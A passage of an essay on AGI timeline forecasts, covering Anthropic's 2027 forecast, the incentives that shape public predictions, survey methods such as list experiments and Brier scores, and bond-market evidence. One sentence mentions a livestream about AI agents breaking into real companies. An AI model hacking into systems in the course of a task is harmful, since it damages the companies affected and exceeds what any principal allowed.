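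The version for general readers was the most confident of the three. This fits the idea that bold claims attract more publicity, though careless editing could also explain it. The government document wasn't cautious throughout, since it also said that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

Greenblatt then proposed a way to check the forecast. He reasoned that powerful AI should at least be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, so the forecast has failed if AI obviously can't do this by the start of July 2027. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and gave 6% himself.

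His main reason was that the forecast required much faster progress than existing trends would produce. METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he expected AI to do worse on a company's real work than on METR's tasks. He also doubted that faster coding would help enough, because he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

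Anthropic hadn't said what milestones to expect before powerful AI, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He compressed the events of *AI 2027* into about 60% of the time. The table compares his milestones with what has since become public.

| Date | What should happen if Anthropic is right | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast | Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI let them produce four times as much |
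| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast, and AI completes 90% of tasks that take a few weeks | Anthropic's staff estimated 12 times in October, but AI completed 80% of only 16-minute research tasks at OpenAI |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Nobody has shown this publicly |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

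Progress is ahead of this schedule according to Anthropic's staff, but very far behind it according to Naam's figures on real research tasks at OpenAI. Although the companies and measures differ, no plausible correction would turn 16 minutes into several weeks.

Progress has also been faster than Greenblatt expected. He thought engineers would be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour horizon by May.

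Amodei's definition also includes proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. AI seems to meet the first criterion but not the second. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The newsletter also says that AI systems remain "remarkably bad" at writing.

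As of December 2026, the forecast will probably fail, but by less than most critics would have guessed a year ago. Greenblatt said that even if his schedule held until June 2026, he would give powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 15% chance. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% to TED-AI, a somewhat higher standard, but their estimate covers all of 2027, while Anthropic's window ends in the spring.

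None of this shows that Anthropic chose an early date to raise money. Greenblatt knew of nobody else at the company with timelines as short as Amodei's and Clark's. That could be because leaders exaggerate, but it could also be because people who sincerely think AGI is near are more likely to found an AI company. Amodei's record does suggest optimism. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and Greenblatt didn't think that had happened.

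Others in the industry have similar incentives. In October 2025 the investor David Blundin, whose fund holds stakes in dozens of AI start-ups, predicted superintelligence in 2026 or 2027. Next Big Idea Club's *The Case for an AI Intelligence Explosion* calls it foolish to dismiss such predictions as marketing, because serious thinkers make them. But serious thinkers can have conflicts of interest and can convince themselves of claims that benefit them.

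The Random Archivist writes in *2027*, a personal blog, that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2026 that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed up Google's work over the next twelve months. Investors hear such a claim as a promise of growth, but they can also hold executives to it, so executives have a reason to promise a faster pace rather than superintelligence by a certain date.

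### Donations, readers and status

Charities that warn about AI need people to think the problem is urgent, even though they don't profit from selling AI. A participant in the 2019 discussion thought non-profits and academics had even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because more people want their advice when they do.

Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates* is an unusually open example of financial pressure. During *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026), a livestream about AI agents breaking into real companies, he asked viewers to donate, calling it a critical moment. This isn't dishonest, and the break-ins were real. But a host who raises money this way would find it harder to announce that AGI now looks thirty years away.

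Alarm can also help companies. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says such forecasts may be partly a marketing strategy for some people. She warns about technology companies that sell risk management while adding to the risk. She thinks AI forecasts differ so widely because nobody has a clue. That goes too far, since many of the forecasts are for different events, but it is a fair warning against trusting whichever forecast is most frightening.

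Status matters too, at least among people who already expect superintelligence. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz sorts people into four positions by how much they think AI will eventually be able to do. The two he calls reasonable are held by people who expect AI to do far more than it does now. The ranking doesn't cover timing, but in November he wrote in thezvi that giving superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance is "a clear mistake".

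He may well be right, but a reader who wants his respect has to justify a late date more than an early one. Outside these circles, the pressure is reversed. A caller to one of Shapira's shows, *Q&A* (2026), wore a disguise because he worked in technology and didn't want people to know he was a "doomer".

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) suggests how to recognise a community whose dates depend more on its mood than on its evidence. He compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. If he is right, AGI should always seem close, and the predicted dates should keep moving later as they approach. The AI Futures Project did move its dates later in 2025, but in 2026 it moved them earlier and gave specific measurements as its reasons. That counts against the comparison, though a quiet 2027 would make it more plausible again.

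### Whether the authors of *AI 2027* chose the date for effect

Kokotajlo has denied choosing the date to scare people. He has since published later dates, which supports his denial, because someone trying to frighten people would have little reason to postpone them. But his denial covers only his own motives. Alexander, a co-author, later wrote in Astral Codex Ten that AGI by 2027 had only a 25% chance.

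The title is a separate issue from the estimate. Yudkowsky wrote that he shook his head at it because he thought it gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain. Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained in time. In an internal survey, Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussion had persuaded him that the title should be short and contain "27". In hindsight, he thinks only his third choice would have been better.

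Supporters said no title other than "AI 2027" would have attracted as much attention. They were probably right, which is why the title is better evidence of pressure than the forecast is. The authors seem to have believed their probabilities, but the title made 2027 far more prominent than those probabilities did.

Audiences can also skew the forecasts the public hears toward early dates by sharing the most exciting ones, even if no forecaster exaggerates. Suppose ten honest forecasters have medians of 2027, 2029, 2031 and so on up to 2045, for an average of 2036. If only the three earliest forecasts spread, the public hears an average of 2029. One participant in the discussion of Valentine's post agreed that very short timelines get too much coverage, and wanted someone to write similar scenarios with later dates.

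Some critics think the forecasts are wrong but still believe the forecasters are sincere. Naam calls the staff of METR and the AI Futures Project honest, and blames their errors on a lack of real-world data. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says believers shouldn't be dismissed as charlatans, partly because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records.

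### Whether conduct reveals belief

Another way to test sincerity is to look at what people do. Zvi's newsletter of 19 November 2026 makes this argument in a heading, "If you fully believed that, you would act differently."

Pensions are the usual example. Someone who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 should save almost as much as someone who doesn't, though the Irish Times asked why anyone would pay into a pension given that chance. A 10% chance of not living to collect a pension lowers its expected value by only 10%, and an extra return of about a third of a percentage point a year would make up for that over thirty years. Even someone who puts the chance at 60% has, by that estimate, a 40% chance of growing old and needing the money.

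The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who expect disaster why they don't short the market (bet that share prices will fall). But nobody could collect the winnings after an extinction, and AI might make companies extremely profitable first. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, calculates that even a "doomer" could value shares at 20 times their yearly earnings.

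A standard formula shows how this is possible:

price / yearly earnings = 1/(*r* + *h* − *g*)

Here *r* is the yearly return an investor wants, *h* is the yearly chance of losing everything, and *g* is the growth rate of earnings. If *r* is 8%, *h* is 7% and *g* is 10% (invented figures), the answer is 20.

Shapira concedes that Cowen has a stronger point about interest rates. People who expect either catastrophe or enormous wealth within a few years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise if many investors think this way. But interest rates reflect what investors in general believe, so they can't show whether Kokotajlo or Christiano is sincere.

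Bets are a less clean test of whether people believe in short timelines than they seem. A commenter on the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Since money might be useless to a winner after AGI, the sceptic would pay first and get the money back with interest if AGI didn't arrive. Suppose the believer receives $10,000 now and owes $15,000 in three years. Repaying a bank loan at 8% would take only about $12,600, so a sincere believer should prefer the bank. The commenter anticipated this and said that believers should borrow from banks until it no longer pays, then take the bet as well. But few people can borrow that much, and someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in time would still expect an even chance of having to repay it all.

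Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, and backed the forecast with money by running an investment fund of the same name. One would expect this from someone who believed the forecast, but also from someone who had found that bold forecasts attract clients. In July 2026 his lenders demanded more collateral than the fund could easily provide, and its assets fell to $10 billion. The losses don't tell us much about when AGI will arrive, because a fund that borrows heavily can fail even if its bets are right in the long run.

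Companies' plans could be more revealing than individuals' savings, because companies must plan building and spending years ahead. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Anthropic was then projecting revenue of $34.5 billion for 2027, and said that "AGI by 2027" ought to mean something far scarier. The projection did not fit a forecast of a "country of geniuses". However, a company has good reason to show investors a cautious projection, and this one predates much of the boom in coding agents.

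The same belief can also lead people to act in opposite ways. In the discussion of Valentine's post, one person said they would work about as hard if their timeline became 5 years shorter or 15 years longer. Another thought people should rest now and sprint when the end was closer.

Actions are good evidence of a person's beliefs only when people with different beliefs would act differently. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so his refusal is good evidence that he sincerely distrusted the company. It is weaker evidence that he expected AGI in a particular year, since someone who expected it in 2035 might have refused too.

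### Which way the pressure runs

The direction depends on who is speaking and who is listening:

| Speaker | Audience | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|
| AI executives and investors | Shareholders, customers and recruits | Earlier |
| Safety charities, newsletters and shows | Donors and readers | Earlier and more alarming |
| People who work on AI risk | One another | Earlier, especially since November 2026 |
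| Academics | Colleagues who expect AGI around mid-century | Later |
| Technology workers outside AI-risk circles | Colleagues and managers | Later, or silence |
| AI company staff with inside evidence | The public | Silence |

The speakers in the first two rows reach the most people, so the dates the public hears are probably too early on average. Someone who spends their time among academics or ordinary technology workers may get the opposite impression.

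The same person can also face different pressures from different audiences. A safety researcher might stress 2027 to a donor and "some time in the next few decades" to a university hiring committee, without saying anything false to either.

An estimate is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests. Ege Erdil works for an AI company, for example, so commercial pressure is unlikely to explain his median of 2040. A professor who says 2028 to sceptical colleagues deserves extra attention for the same reason. Either could still be wrong, but there is one less reason to doubt that they mean what they say.

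## How far private and public estimates differ

Researchers can feel pressure to shade their estimates without giving in to it. The direct test would be to compare the same researchers' private and public estimates, but nobody seems to have published such a study. The available evidence is testimony, a few informal polls, and some surveys and anonymous interviews, all with different people answering different questions.

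### Testimony from inside the field

In *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, where he also described the stigma against short timelines, Kokotajlo said that there was no consensus outsiders could check, but that everyone he considered reasonable had a median between roughly 2 and 40 years away. He added that people with timelines under 15 years who did speak publicly were careful to be evasive about their arguments.

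Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued against Kokotajlo and worried about a cascade toward short timelines. He thought Kokotajlo was implying a consensus without "legible evidence" for it, and he knew of almost no solid defence of Kokotajlo's view, even in private. Kokotajlo denied claiming a consensus, and the two agreed to give numbers instead of saying "short" and "long".

Ngo was right that nobody could check the private range. Kokotajlo called people who expected AGI in more than 50 years "pretty silly", so his range excluded them more or less by definition. Cotra's published median, then 30 to 35 years away, fell well inside that range, so the range doesn't show a hidden agreement on early dates either.

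*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) contains similar testimony about universities. A researcher at a leading AI company said that in an academic setting "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both describe a taboo, but neither says that they or anyone they know gave a later date than they thought likely.

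An admission of having softened a public estimate would be better evidence, but few people have made one. The forum moderator who regretted having been too cautious comes closest, though that regret was about how to talk about AI danger in general. Forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 in November 2026 said they had learned something new, not that they had been hiding their views. People who admit to softening an estimate also admit to having misled others, so the scarcity of admissions is only weak evidence that the practice is rare.

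### Anonymous interviews and informal polls

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They promised anonymity and let participants review their quotes before publication. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

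Even with anonymity, the academics were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than the company researchers. If academics mostly held short timelines and were hiding them, the two groups should have given more similar answers. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. A taboo can stop people from forming an estimate, which changes what they believe without creating a gap between their private and public views.

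These interviews can't show the size of any gap between private and public estimates. Field and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities, and they recruited ten participants through contacts and recommendations. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios, while more sceptical participants said companies have a reason to exaggerate. Anonymity doesn't remove either influence, because people can sincerely believe what their employer encourages them to believe.

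Two polls at METR give numerical estimates. An intern asked colleagues when AI would be able to automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. More than half gave a median before the end of 2030. The intern's best guess for the whole staff was about 80%, but the intern warned that the method wasn't robust.

METR's official language was much more cautious. In its pilot study, METR (2025) said only that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". The two statements are compatible and concern different milestones, but few readers of the pilot study would guess the other statement. The public can get a milder impression without anyone being dishonest, because an organisation can publish only what its data support while its staff believe something stronger.

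Respondents to the other poll estimated how long METR's 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported a comparable figure. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. METR's most recent result was then 2 hours 42 minutes. With about a year to go, growth at METR's well-known seven-month doubling time would have brought the horizon to roughly 9 hours, while the poll implied a median a little above 20 hours.

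The staff therefore expected faster progress than METR's best-known trend, and they were right, since Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by May. But METR soon published faster trends, and someone had posted the poll results online, so this looks more like a delay in publishing than a lasting secret.

### Larger surveys

Surveys that report only combined answers have so far tended to produce later dates than AI researchers give under their own names, which is the opposite of what we would expect if many researchers were hiding short timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. If AI could complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate in May 2026, and that length doubled every four months, it would reach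 eight hours before the end of the year. The experts expected much slower progress than this trend, even though they didn't have to defend a date in public.

METR's pilot survey, run with the same institute, covered speed as well as date. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or at least three times as fast. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

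The experts' figure is close to the 10–20% that Erdil gives under his own name for a similar event, and far below Kokotajlo's. It doesn't suggest that experts privately hold more extreme views than people publish. But METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey also predates most of the evidence that changed minds in 2026.

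Surveys can also mislead if the people who answer aren't typical. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. If 20% of researchers had short timelines, and 25% of them replied but only 12.5% of everyone else did, the response rate would be 15%, yet a third of the respondents would have short timelines. AI Impacts took steps to reduce this kind of bias, but with a low response rate, the results could still be substantially biased in either direction.

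All of these comparisons are between different people. Kokotajlo's poll comes closest to comparing estimates from the same people, because respondents gave one estimate before deferring to others and one after. But they gave both openly, so the poll measures how much they defer to others, not how much they conceal.

Better evidence could come from a simple study in which a trusted outsider asks forecasters who have published a probability to give a confidential one for the same milestone and date, then releases only the average difference. Both estimates would have to come from the same week, since many people's views changed sharply in November 2026. Some forecasters might repeat their public number to appear consistent, so the measured difference would be a minimum.

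### List experiments

Social scientists have a method for people who don't trust a promise of confidentiality. In a list experiment, respondents can reveal a view to the survey without revealing it to anyone as individuals. For AI researchers, it could work like this:

1. The survey includes three harmless statements, such as "I have lived in more than one country", "I reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I first trained in a field other than computer science".
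2. The sensitive statement is "I think AI will probably automate AI research by the end of 2028".
3. A random half of the respondents see only the harmless statements, and the other half see all four.
4. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

Suppose the average count is 1.1 in the first group and 1.4 in the second. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.1 to both averages. The extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 30% of respondents agree with it. The researchers could then ask the first group the sensitive question directly, with names attached. If only 18% said yes, about 12% of respondents would agree with the statement but not admit it under their own names.

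The method protects people only if the list is well chosen. Anyone who answers "four" reveals that they hold the sensitive view, so the three harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person. The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the other three.

List experiments protect privacy but give much less precise estimates. If the counts people report have a standard deviation of 0.9, a list experiment with 200 people and a result of 30% has a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 55%. Asking the same number of people directly would narrow that to about 24–36%, and a list experiment would need around 3,100 people to be as precise. AI Impacts' survey was almost large enough for that, but METR's polls were far too small.

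In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) combine the results of 30 years of list experiments. They find that reluctance to answer honestly usually shifts results by less than 10 percentage points, and on some topics hardly at all. Even with a full 10-point shift, a direct question would typically come closer to the truth than a list experiment with only 200 people.

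Their result mainly concerns political and social topics, but it is the best available guide to the likely size of the gap in a broad survey of AI researchers. It suggests that the 12-point gap in the example would be unusually large. It is a much weaker guide to the gap among a company's employees, who may be bound by a confidentiality agreement as well as face disapproval.

Gaps in opposite directions could also cancel out in a single average. If 10% of academics conceal an early date and 10% of company researchers claim one they don't believe, a sample with equal numbers from each group would show no gap. A useful study would have to analyse the groups separately, which requires an even larger sample.

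Another technique, the endorsement experiment, could measure the stigma itself. *Research on Elicitation of Truthful Answers to Sensitive Survey Questions* describes how respondents in these experiments judge a policy while researchers vary who they say supports it. Researchers could ask academics to rate a plan to monitor automated AI research, and tell half of them that its supporters expect such automation by 2028. If that half rated the plan lower, people with short timelines would have a good reason to stay quiet.

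### Scores and bets

Anonymity removes a reason to distort an estimate but doesn't give people a reason to think hard about it. A proper scoring rule does, because forecasters expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

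Consider again the researcher who privately gives automated AI research a 40% chance by the end of 2028, but says 22.5% in public. By the researcher's own estimate, the expected scores are:

- for saying 22.5%: 0.4 × (1 − 0.225)² + 0.6 × 0.225² ≈ 0.271
- for saying 40%: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.240

Honesty wins by 0.031, which is the square of the 17.5-point difference between the two forecasts. Exaggerating to 57.5% would cost exactly as much.

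But this penalty is small. If a survey paid each forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times their score, shading would cost this researcher about $31, and a researcher who was afraid of losing a grant would accept that loss. Shading by 5 points would cost $2.50. Scores therefore work best when colleagues can't see individual forecasts. A prize for the single best forecaster would be worse than no prize, because it would encourage the kind of exaggeration that Ottaviani and Sørensen found in forecasting contests.

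Prediction markets can offer larger rewards, but only if the winners can collect the money and still have a use for it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI automates AI research by the end of 2028, and every trader believes the chance is 40%. They also think that in half of those cases, catastrophe or extreme abundance would soon make money worthless. Each trader then sees a 20% chance of winning money that still matters and a 60% chance of losing the stake. The bet breaks even at 25 cents, so the market would show 25% even though every trader believes the chance is 40%.

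The problem mostly disappears for earlier milestones, such as a 32-hour time horizon, because money should still be useful when the market pays out. Markets are therefore much better for testing the early steps of a sharp-takeoff forecast than its end.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for people's beliefs in the bond market instead. Investors there have to decide how much they care about having money in the future, even if they don't bet on AI.

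This is the argument behind Cowen's point about interest rates: people who expect either great wealth or extinction have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation). A simple textbook formula contains both effects:

real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

Here *ρ* measures impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 7% a year adds 5 percentage points to the interest rate. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds the same amount.

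In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The test has limited power even if the theory is right. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year interest rate, which could easily go unnoticed among the other things that move the rate. Low rates are good evidence that most investors don't expect AI to transform the world soon, but weak evidence that they put the chance below 10%.

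Critics have also questioned the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades to life, people might want more money in the future, not less. Another critic doubted that people who expect a disaster would borrow and spend, since they may plan for the futures in which they survive.

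Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca, built on different assumptions, predict opposite effects of transformative AI on interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households with more wealth when transformative AI arrives will control more of the AI labour that replaces workers. Competition for that wealth raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. In a model he published a year later, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Interest rates could then be low even if many people expected transformative AI.

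*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) provides the best evidence on how bond markets respond to new AI models. It examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On the simplest version of the theory, impressive new models should push yields up, but yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

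The fall in yields was concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, yields changed less, and the change could have been chance. To test the overall result, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a fall this large within 15 trading days of a release would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With a 30-day window the figure was 13%, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one.

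In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world without scarcity) by 0.098 percentage points. Both are hard to believe as full explanations. If the effects of all 30 releases added up, investors would have cut their growth forecasts during an AI boom by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth rate.

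Other explanations don't require investors to have become gloomier. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post that the economists Howard Kung and James Paron wrote with a colleague, proposes that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and makes its debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. The type of model may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. The total effect across both types is hard to distinguish from zero.

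Investors seem to treat new AI models as news about the whole economy. But economists disagree about whether a belief in transformative AI should raise or lower bond yields, so they can't yet use yields to infer when investors expect it. Even if they could, the estimate would reveal little about the private views of a few hundred AI researchers, who together don't have enough money to move the market for US government debt.
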